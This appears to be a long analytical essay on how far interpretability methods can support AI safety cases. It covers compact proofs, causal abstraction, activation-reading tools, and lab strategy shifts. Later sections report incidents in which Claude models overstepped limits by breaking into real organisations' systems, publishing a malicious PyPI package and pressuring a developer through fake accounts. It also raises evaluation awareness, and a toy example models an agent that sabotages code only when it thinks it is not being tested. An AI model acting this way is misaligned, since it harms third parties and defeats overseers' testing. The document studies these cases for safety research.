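Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The graph can therefore show that something unexplained pushed the model towards an answer, but not what caused the push. This may not matter much for a claim about capitals. But a developer who wanted to argue that the agent has no hidden harmful goal would have to explain why the goal couldn't be in the errors. A small average error wouldn't be enough, because a transcoder is trained on ordinary text, and a goal that affects one prompt in a million would add almost nothing to the average.

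### A trial on a known mechanism

Researchers can judge a method by trying it where they already know the answer. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this with GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons work together to suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

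The researchers trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, which predicted the right token 59% of the time. They built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and picked out the most influential features. They then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts to see which answers each feature promoted.

The method found relevant features. The one that contributed most to the answer "18" was typically active just before the later years in passages full of dates, including one year in Roman numerals. Unlike the neurons in the earlier study, it promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, whatever the starting year was, so it could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature, by contrast, was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted answers between about 10 and 30.

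Goodfire concludes that the transcoder can find interesting structure semi-automatically but may divide the computation differently from earlier methods. That seems right, and it should worry anyone who wants to cite a graph in a safety case. A reader of the 1711 graph might mistake the second feature for a general part of the mechanism, although it plays no role when the war began in 1750. Other features presumably take its place for other years, but a graph of one prompt can't show them.

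### Models designed to be explained

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many parts as they could while the rest still did the task well. They removed each part by setting it to its average value.

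One task was to close a quoted string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the small circuit found for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes double marks from single ones, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the text. The circuit can do the task with the rest of the model removed, and the model fails without the circuit. Across the tasks studied, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

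These explanations have a much smaller remainder than an attribution graph, but they are explanations of small models doing simple tasks. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they found it hard to keep larger ones interpretable. They also have preliminary results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones. RobotCorp's agent is an ordinary model, so a clear account of a sparse model would support a claim about the agent only if somebody showed that the two work the same way.

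### Predicting what nobody has tested

Gao and colleagues also give a good example of an explanation that extends to untested inputs. In another task, their model had to decide whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. They found that it decided by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. If that is how the model counts brackets, a long list should dilute the average and lead the model to use one bracket where two are needed. They tried long lists, and the model made this mistake.

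Unlike most explanations, one that extends this far describes how each part responds across a range of inputs, not just on one prompt. It also identifies a property of the inputs that success depends on, in this case their length, and makes a prediction that could have been wrong. To use such an explanation in a safety case, a developer would also have to show that the remainder stays small on the new inputs, and be able to detect when the model is using a different mechanism. With circuit tracing, the developer could monitor the size of the error terms during use. A sudden increase would be a reason to stop relying on the explanation, although a small error wouldn't prove that it still applied.

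Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They cite the neuroscientists Leavitt and Morcos, who complained that much interpretability research builds intuitions without offering hypotheses that an experiment could refute. For example, "this circuit handles deception" is compatible with almost any result, whereas "removing this circuit will stop the agent hiding failed tests from its user but won't change how many tests it fails" could easily turn out to be false. A developer should write down such predictions before running the experiment, because researchers can find a plausible story for most patterns of activation once they know what the model did.

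Reproducibility matters most when a model's output looks fine. Lee and colleagues describe models that learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Many did well when given only one of the two sentences, so they were relying on accidental clues in the data. Researchers discovered this by experimenting with the inputs. Interpretability could in principle find such shortcuts earlier, but only if its methods identify the same mechanism each time someone applies them.

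A formal guarantee can also extend a finding beyond one prompt. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start with an observation about attention on a single input and calculate whether it must hold for every input within a bounded distance. For example, they ask whether the same tokens still receive the most attention. A positive answer covers infinitely many small perturbations, which sampling could not do. But numerical closeness isn't the same as similarity of meaning, and the inputs that worry a developer, such as a new kind of attack, may be far from any the researchers examined.

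### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, with *compact proofs* that cover a whole range of inputs at once. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time. Running a model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs would also prove its accuracy. This requires no understanding of the model, but with longer inputs or bigger vocabularies there are soon too many inputs to check.

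Gross and colleagues' explanation is that the model pays much more attention to larger numbers and then copies what it attends to. To see how this can replace millions of tests, take some rounded averages from their models and treat them as exact. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by 3.4. Attending to a number raises its score as an answer by 21 times its share of the attention. The largest number *M* therefore beats another number *x* by a margin of

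21 × (share of attention on *M* − share of attention on *x*)

The remainder is everything else in the model. Most of it comes from a path that bypasses attention, whose contributions to the scores are around 2.5 in size. If no contribution is larger than that, the remainder can change the difference between two scores by at most 5, so the model must be right whenever the margin is above 5.

For the input 9, 8, 8, 8, the attention is in the ratio 3.4 to 1 to 1 to 1, so the 9 gets 53% and the three 8s together get 47%. The margin is only 1.3, and the remainder could reverse it. For 9, 8, 8, 7, the margin is 5.2, which is just enough to outweigh the remainder. Every other pattern is safer than 9, 8, 8, 7, so the proof fails to cover only inputs with three copies of the number just below the largest. There are 252 of these, because the largest number can take 63 values and be in any of four places.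 We have therefore shown that the model is right on at least 99.998% of inputs without running it on any of them.

Suppose we know less about the remainder, only that it moves scores apart by at most 12. If the largest number appears once and the runner-up is one below it, the margin is at most 11.5, so the proof fails on about a million inputs and the guarantee drops to 94%. If the limit is 21, there is no guarantee, because no margin exceeds 21. The model is the same in all three cases and may be right on every input, so the guarantee gets weaker only because we know less about the part we haven't explained.

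Real models are less tidy. The attention and copying vary from number to number, and a proof has to assume the worst about whatever it doesn't calculate. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Separate attention, copying and the direct path, then check representative inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
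| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking most combinations | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same simplifications with a cruder limit on what they leave out | 2²² | 0.0003% |

The second proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and uses them to cover the rest. This takes about four million times less computation than the first proof and gives up less than five percentage points of accuracy. The shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, so the guarantee weakens wherever the explanation isn't quite true of the model. Gross and colleagues found suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations give a better trade-off between a proof's length and the tightness of its guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations that researchers have found by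 other methods, since this favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

The main obstacle to using the method on larger models is noise, meaning whatever each part of the network does that the explanation doesn't cover. If researchers don't know how these unexplained effects combine, they must assume the worst case. The total they assume can be large enough to make the guarantee useless, even if the actual total is tiny. This already happens with a one-layer model in the last row of the table.

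Researchers have since extended compact proofs to models that do modular addition (as on a clock) and more general operations of the same sort. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies a further bottleneck, that people write the proofs by hand, and explores deriving them from automatically learned features. Automation could remove that bottleneck, but an automatic prover would still have to deal with the noise. A related method from Hadad and colleagues finds circuits that provably agree with a model throughout a continuous region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both approaches currently work only on small models.

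Even a compact proof about RobotCorp's agent would leave two gaps. First, it would need a formal definition of the behaviour, which exists for "outputs the largest number" but not for "doesn't sabotage the code". Second, the proofs so far concern average accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy doesn't rule out errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and someone trying to make the model fail wouldn't choose inputs at random.

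### Several circuits for one behaviour

We have assumed so far that there is one correct explanation to find. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to list every candidate explanation. They usually found many that fitted. Several circuits within one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for it inside the network, several different algorithms fitted, and the same algorithm fitted in more than one place.

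A network can contain two circuits that compute the same function. For example, it can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". If the network has a circuit for each method and adds up their results, either circuit gives the right answers by itself. A researcher who finds one circuit and checks that it reproduces the behaviour has no reason to look for the other.

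Testing more varied sentences resolves whether a neuron responds to doctors or to men, but other ambiguities can remain even after every possible input has been tested. Two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations, and a researcher can test all four and still have several explanations left. Interventions rule out some of these, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one could also pass the usual causal tests.

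How much it matters which explanation is correct depends on the safety claim. If every explanation that fits the evidence predicts good behaviour on every input in scope, the developer doesn't need to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view like this, in which explanations only need to support prediction and control. The choice becomes important when the explanations give different predictions for new inputs, or when the developer wants to repair the model. Disabling one circuit for sabotage won't help much if the model has another. A developer who cites a circuit should therefore say what other circuits the researchers looked for, and whether the safety claim would hold if one of those were the correct explanation.

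Wang and colleagues tested whether a circuit in GPT-2 was faithful, complete and minimal. A faithful circuit performs the task about as well as the whole model. A complete circuit leaves out nothing that matters, which they tested by removing the same parts from the circuit and the whole model and checking that performance fell equally in both. In a minimal circuit, every part contributes to the task. The completeness test is the most useful for safety because it can reveal backup routes that would keep the model working if the circuit failed. But nobody can try every combination of removals in a large model. Barez and colleagues argue that the field needs a standard way to evaluate mechanistic claims, and propose a framework that judges them on several dimensions. A circuit that does well on one measure can do badly on another, so a single score for faithfulness isn't enough to support a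 safety claim.

### Two laboratories change their aims

The two AI developers best known for this research have both moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. It now looks for problems whose solution would make advanced AI safer, and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which are tests on current models that stand in for the eventual goal. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning.

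The team had been disappointed by its own and others' progress on full explanations. It reports that approximation error in methods such as sparse autoencoders remains large and "shows no signs of going away", and that backup pathways make interventions hard to interpret. The best explanations cover one prompt and one word of output, but the important behaviours now involve long chains of reasoning and tool use over many steps. The team also sees no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to compete with the most capable models.

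Google DeepMind's leading example of the new approach is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its evaluation awareness. The researchers understood the model very incompletely, but the intervention still revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. This is a good argument for relying on partial understanding when a claim requires only causal intervention, but it doesn't show that partial understanding is enough for claims that require more.

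Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed circuit tracing, announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

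Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more, which makes tools that read activations more valuable. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to these incidents. Monitoring requires prediction and investigating a single incident requires causal intervention, so Anthropic's new priorities should produce better evidence for both kinds of claim.

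Neither team says full explanation is impossible. Google DeepMind calls it one bet among several and says it might work with more time and investment, but argues for judging ambitious research by its results on practical tasks rather than by approximation error. Those results are a better guide to whether a method is useful. But a safety case that claims something is absent needs to report both the results and the approximation error, because the size of the unexplained remainder determines how much the explanation could have missed.

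### The case for continuing

Some researchers think the change is a mistake. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that asking how each project will have an impact steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, which could substantially reduce the risk. Both may be right, since a few people can pursue full explanations while most do something else. But a discovery made in twenty years won't help anyone who has to judge a safety case next year.

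*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares the field with biology. Biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and neural networks ought to be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can also read every activation and repeat any experiment exactly, which biologists can't do. But biology has been most successful at explaining particular mechanisms, and that success gives less reason to expect a complete account of a whole organism that rules out unknown parts.

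The most direct evidence for optimism comes from Goodfire's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to conclude that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and avoid the error introduced by training a transcoder or autoencoder first. He attributes much of the apparent confusion to neurons that start with one job and gain related ones. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. He estimates that about 90% of cases have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable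 by its most generous measure. He calls his conclusion a working hypothesis and says the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested such descriptions on a newer Qwen model, using AI agents to run experiments on each neuron and write a short description of it. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though telling them from near misses would be much harder. The researchers also replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. This second test is demanding because a vague description would not restore what the neuron does, but it covered only strong activations.

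Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that a researcher could explain most of what the model does on a given input from a small share of its activity. The result is less reassuring about rare behaviour, because a small average error can hide large errors on rare inputs. Even with accurate descriptions of the individual neurons, a researcher would still need to explain how they work together to have a mechanism, and work on compact proofs shows how quickly small gaps in an explanation can add up.

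According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

The strongest reason to continue pursuing full explanations is that some safety claims have no good substitute for one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that developers can currently learn that a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, exists only by finding one that works. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Testing can't establish that every jailbreak is blocked, because the range of possible inputs is unlimited.

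No developer currently has an explanation of a frontier model complete enough to show that the model has no hidden harmful goal, or that it will behave well on inputs very different from its tests. Both laboratories are putting more of their effort elsewhere, so it would be unwise for a safety case to rely on having such an explanation before release. RobotCorp could restrict its agent to work that resembles the tests, or argue that its monitors and reviewers would stop an agent that had a harmful goal. It could still use a partial explanation to decide what to test next, as Gao and colleagues did when their account of bracket counting led them to try long lists.

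## Judging a translation into beliefs and goals

A complete mechanistic explanation of RobotCorp's agent would list its parts and how they interact, without mentioning goals. Someone would still have to work out which parts, if any, amount to a goal. The claim that a model has no hidden harmful goal depends on this kind of translation from parts to goals, unless researchers can measure how often a search would find such a goal.

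### Why safety claims mention beliefs and goals

An activation vector belongs to one token in one run of the model, whereas a goal connects behaviour across many runs. An agent that wanted to stay in use might flatter its users, hide a mistake or copy its own weights, depending on the situation. These actions have little in common as computations, but they lead to the same outcome. Two models could also share a goal with very different activations, just as two chess programs with different code can both play to win.

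Safety claims refer to beliefs and goals partly because nobody can list every harmful action in advance. "The agent isn't trying to harm anyone" covers actions that its testers never thought of. The right response to an incident can also depend on what the model believed. If RobotCorp's agent deleted a customer's database because it mistook the database for a test copy, clearer labels may be enough. If the agent knew the database was real, RobotCorp should probably stop using the agent.

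Describing a model in terms of beliefs and goals can imply more than the evidence supports. If Anna believes a shop is closed, we expect her to stay home, say it's closed if asked, and change her mind if she sees customers inside. "The model believes it is being tested" suggests a similar set of tendencies, but a probe may have found only one of them.

### Swapping parts of two runs

Causal abstraction is the most precise account of what makes a high-level description true of a network. It requires a high-level model, which is a small set of variables with rules for computing each one, and a mapping from each variable to the part of the activations that stands for it. Researchers then make matching changes to the network and the high-level model and compare the results.

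Researchers make these changes with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy the activations thought to represent a variable from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. They then run the high-level model on the base input, but set the same variable to the value it takes on the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the high-level model correctly predicts the network's output.

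Imagine that RobotCorp's agent is a tiny network with three yes-or-no inputs: *c*₁, whether the customer's name looks invented; *c*₂, whether the computer's clock is wrong; and *o*, whether the agent has an opportunity to plant a flaw. Its three activations, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, simply copy these inputs as ones and zeros. It plants a flaw when *h*₃ − *h*₁ − *h*₂ is above zero, which happens only if it has an opportunity and neither sign of a test is present. A researcher proposes this high-level model:

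*T* = *c*₁ or *c*₂  ("believes it is being tested")

sabotage = *o* and not *T*

The researcher maps *T* to *h*₁ and *h*₂ together. In the base run, the agent has an opportunity and sees no sign of a test, so it plants a flaw. In the source run, the customer's name looks invented. Copying *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the source run into the base run gives activations of 1, 0 and 1, so the total is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 and the agent behaves well. The high-level model predicts this because *T* is now true. Eight possible inputs make 64 pairs of base and source, and the high-level model predicts the result correctly for all of them.

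If the researcher had mapped *T* to *h*₁ alone, the high-level model would have been right about 56 of the 64 pairs, or 87.5%. Swapping an activation that had no effect would still score 52 out of 64, or 81%, because the agent usually behaves well whatever is swapped. An assessor should ask for this baseline, and for the accuracy on swaps that ought to change the output.

Even a perfect score doesn't justify calling *T* a belief. The experiment tests what *T* does, and "general caution" would fit the results equally well. To rule that out, the high-level model needs more rules. For instance, *T* should become false if the agent learns that the clock is wrong for an innocent reason, and it should determine the agent's answer when someone asks whether this is a test. Each rule allows new swaps that could show the description is wrong.

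### When any algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be simple, and this causes a serious problem. Suppose someone claims that the tiny agent first computes *X*, which is true when exactly one sign of a test is present, and then plants a flaw if it has an opportunity and both *X* and *c*₁ are false. This account gives the right output on all eight inputs, but nothing in the network computes *X*.

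The researcher can still make the swaps work by redescribing the activations as *X*, *h*₁ and *h*₃. This loses no information, because *X* and *h*₁ together determine *h*₂. For each swap, the researcher converts the activations into this form, replaces *X* with its value from the source, and converts them back. The false description is then right about all 64 pairs, because the conversion performs the computation that the network is said to perform.

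In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this is a general problem. Under their assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task, some mapping fits the algorithm to the network perfectly. The most important assumptions are that each layer's activations preserve all the information in the input, and that for each possible output, some setting of those activations produces it. A mapping can then recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and choose new activations that make the network give the required answer.

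They also showed that researchers can find such mappings in practice. In one experiment, small language models from the Pythia family had to supply the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. A flexible mapping fitted a simple algorithm perfectly to models that still had random weights and could not do the task. One Pythia model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start.

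Hilary Putnam raised this problem in *Representation and Reality* (1988), arguing that, with a suitable mapping, every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of computing machine. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a mapping must also be right about what the system would do in states it never enters. Interchange interventions test this kind of claim, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that passing them means little if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

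The usual solution is to allow only linear mappings. This would rule out *X* because no linear mapping can isolate it, for much the same reason that no single feature could recognise every pair of numbers adding up to 5. In the Pythia experiment, linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say it doesn't let them formally justify preferring linear mappings. Models also seem to store some information non-linearly, and a linear mapping could miss it.

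Testing a mapping on new inputs is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on sentences with names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low. For a safety case, requiring a mapping to work on new inputs is probably the more useful restriction, because its predictions about them could have been wrong. Developers should also try the same procedure on a network with random weights. If it scores as well there, the score comes from the mapping rather than from anything the network learned.

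### Tools that put activations into words

Causal abstraction tests a description that somebody has already thought of. Newer tools suggest descriptions, often by training a language model to read activations.

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models to answer questions about activations, such as whether a model is aware of being tested. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training, which combines question-and-answer conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after a set of activations. It finds problems with the conversations and the text prediction, and proposes using better conversations and taking activations from several layers at once.

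An oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone, without using the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording a question could shift its oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle, when asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up story about memorable brand names.

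Their own tool asks no question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation vector **h** and writes a description *z*. The *reconstructor* receives only *z* and tries to recover the activations. Training adjusts both models to minimise the average of

‖**h** − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus this average error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

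The verbaliser writes nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first train both models on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activations, whether or not the descriptions are true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew what information the activations should contain. Performance improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. In one classification test, it rose from 83% to 86%. But the descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, and these did not become less common during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.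 Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that did not.

The researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses and look for independent support. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions indicated that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker well before it answered. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later searched the training data and found such examples. This is good support, because the search could easily have found nothing.

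The Jacobian lens is cheaper to run and doesn't need a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, defines it by asking how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, at the same token and later ones. Averaging this effect over a thousand prompts gives a matrix:

**J**ℓ = average of ∂**h**final / ∂**h**ℓ

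Multiplying an activation vector by **J**ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. These are the words the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. The swap tests a small high-level model in which the clue determines the animal and the animal determines the number of legs. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time.

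A similar experiment supports the word "plan". The model had to complete a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night", and the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, as one would expect if the model was choosing its words to reach a planned ending.

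The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists words without showing how they are related. A list containing "user", "model" and "deceive" would leave unclear who was deceiving whom. The lens also misses some routine processing. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model gave the wrong answer about which language a passage was in, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A well-practised harmful habit might bypass the lens in the same way, and the researchers do not claim that monitoring with the lens would be sufficient.

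Others have had weaker results with the method on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with the older logit lens, which applies the output step directly to the middle layers, without multiplying by **J**ℓ. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Anthropic has since described an improved lens that mostly discards groups of activations that add noise to the average. But *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that a tool of this type finds the variables a model uses, not how the model computes them.

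### What a good reconstruction proves

If a reconstructor can recover activations from a description, the description must contain information about those activations, but its sentences may still be false. The verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which, say, "a king" stands for any ruler. Mentioning a king would then help the reconstructor even if the input text was about an empress.

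Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. These tests don't show whether the descriptions are true, since rewording a false claim leaves it false. The researchers also deleted individual claims and found that, on average, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. The difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

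A description can explain most of the variance and still leave out what matters for behaviour. In one experiment with the Jacobian lens, researchers built a representation of an unspoken step in the model's reasoning, then separated the part made up of a few lens directions from the rest. The lens part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. A natural language autoencoder that explains 70% of the variance could therefore miss the state that determines what the model does, so it is a poor basis for claiming that a model has no harmful goal.

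Even a true description of what the activations encode may not describe a belief. While a model processes a spy novel, its activations presumably encode secrecy and betrayal, but the model isn't betraying anyone. The verbaliser is also a language model and might infer things that the activations don't contain. It is also hard to rule out the opposite mistake of rejecting a true description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even implausible descriptions false, because one of them might be true of the underlying computation. This caution is reasonable, but a description can't support a safety claim if no evidence could count against it.

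Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so they changed things that should affect such a belief and looked for signs of it in 50 descriptions from each transcript. The signs were more common in tests than in real use. Steering the model towards recognising tests made them more common, steering it away made them less common, and making test prompts more realistic never made them more common. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs of awareness, and in seven of those evaluations the model never mentioned a test.

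This is reasonable evidence that the signs tend to rise and fall with the model's belief that it is in a test, but the researchers warn against reading the percentages as measures of how strong that belief is. Only two of 50 real coding sessions showed signs of awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In a blackmail test, the tool found awareness less often than the model stated it outright. The steering result is also partly circular, because Anthropic had used an activation oracle to check whether steering removed recognition of tests, and here steering helped to check another tool that reads activations. Both tools could be tracking how artificial a text seems, which isn't quite the same as whether the model believes it is in a test.

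### What did Claude believe about its targets?

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing exercises that required finding a hidden piece of data on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. Anthropic's explanation at the time was that Claude appeared to have believed the real targets were part of the simulation.

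In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and revised this explanation. Anthropic conceded that Claude's statements were not enough to support such a confident account of its beliefs. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. The model kept writing throughout that the environment was simulated.

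Anthropic first checked whether the model could recognise the evidence that the internet was real. It showed each piece of evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then changed the evidence at points in the original transcript and reran the model from there. In reruns that started just before the model committed to the upload, stronger signs of a real system raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

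Finally, the researchers examined the activations. Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, or 19%, natural language autoencoders gave a signal that the environment was real, with nothing in the surrounding text to account for it. The researchers also used a tool that compares activations with those that usually come before a given word. They found representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, against 8.2% in a comparison set.

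Anthropic calls these findings inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not match its internal state, which seems right. According to one description, a real Stripe payment page had loaded, though the model had called the page simulated. This could reveal an unspoken belief or just describe a page that looked like Stripe's, as a good imitation would. To interpret the 19%, we would need to know how often the same signal appears when the environment really is simulated.

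The other incidents that Anthropic studied in depth show how differently a belief can relate to behaviour:

| Model | Its stated view | What changed its behaviour | What its internals suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | An explicit statement that the host is real, but not weaker evidence | Possible unspoken doubts |
| Internal research model | The internet is a complete replica | Statements inserted into its reasoning: it stopped in every rerun if told the target was real, and in none if told it was simulated | Possible rationalisation |
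| Opus 4.7 | The target is real but part of the exercise | A notice forbidding access, which cut actions against the target from 69% to 23%; evidence that the company was real had no effect | No findings reported |

The evidence about Opus 4.7 is the easiest to interpret. The model said it was allowed to attack the target, and it mostly stopped when it saw a notice to the contrary. Neither finding required access to its activations. Changing what a model reads and seeing how it responds tests whether a supposed belief responds to evidence and guides action, and Anthropic learned more from these experiments than from its interpretability tools.

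The internal evidence about the research model is weaker. In 225 answers, the model said that it would not attack a real target, but it carried on with its task in 210 of them. The autoencoder showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of those 210. Anthropic also looked at answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, and found no reliable sign of rationalisation. If that comparison included only the other 15 answers, it shows very little, because a rate of 10 in 210 would produce no signs in 15 answers about half the time. The description "building a justification for continuing" may also be an accurate summary of what an answer says, as Anthropic notes about similar descriptions of Mythos 5.

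A later dispute shows why settling such questions would be valuable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Only the first explanation would justify more confidence in how the models will behave in real use.

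### Whether the descriptions are literally true

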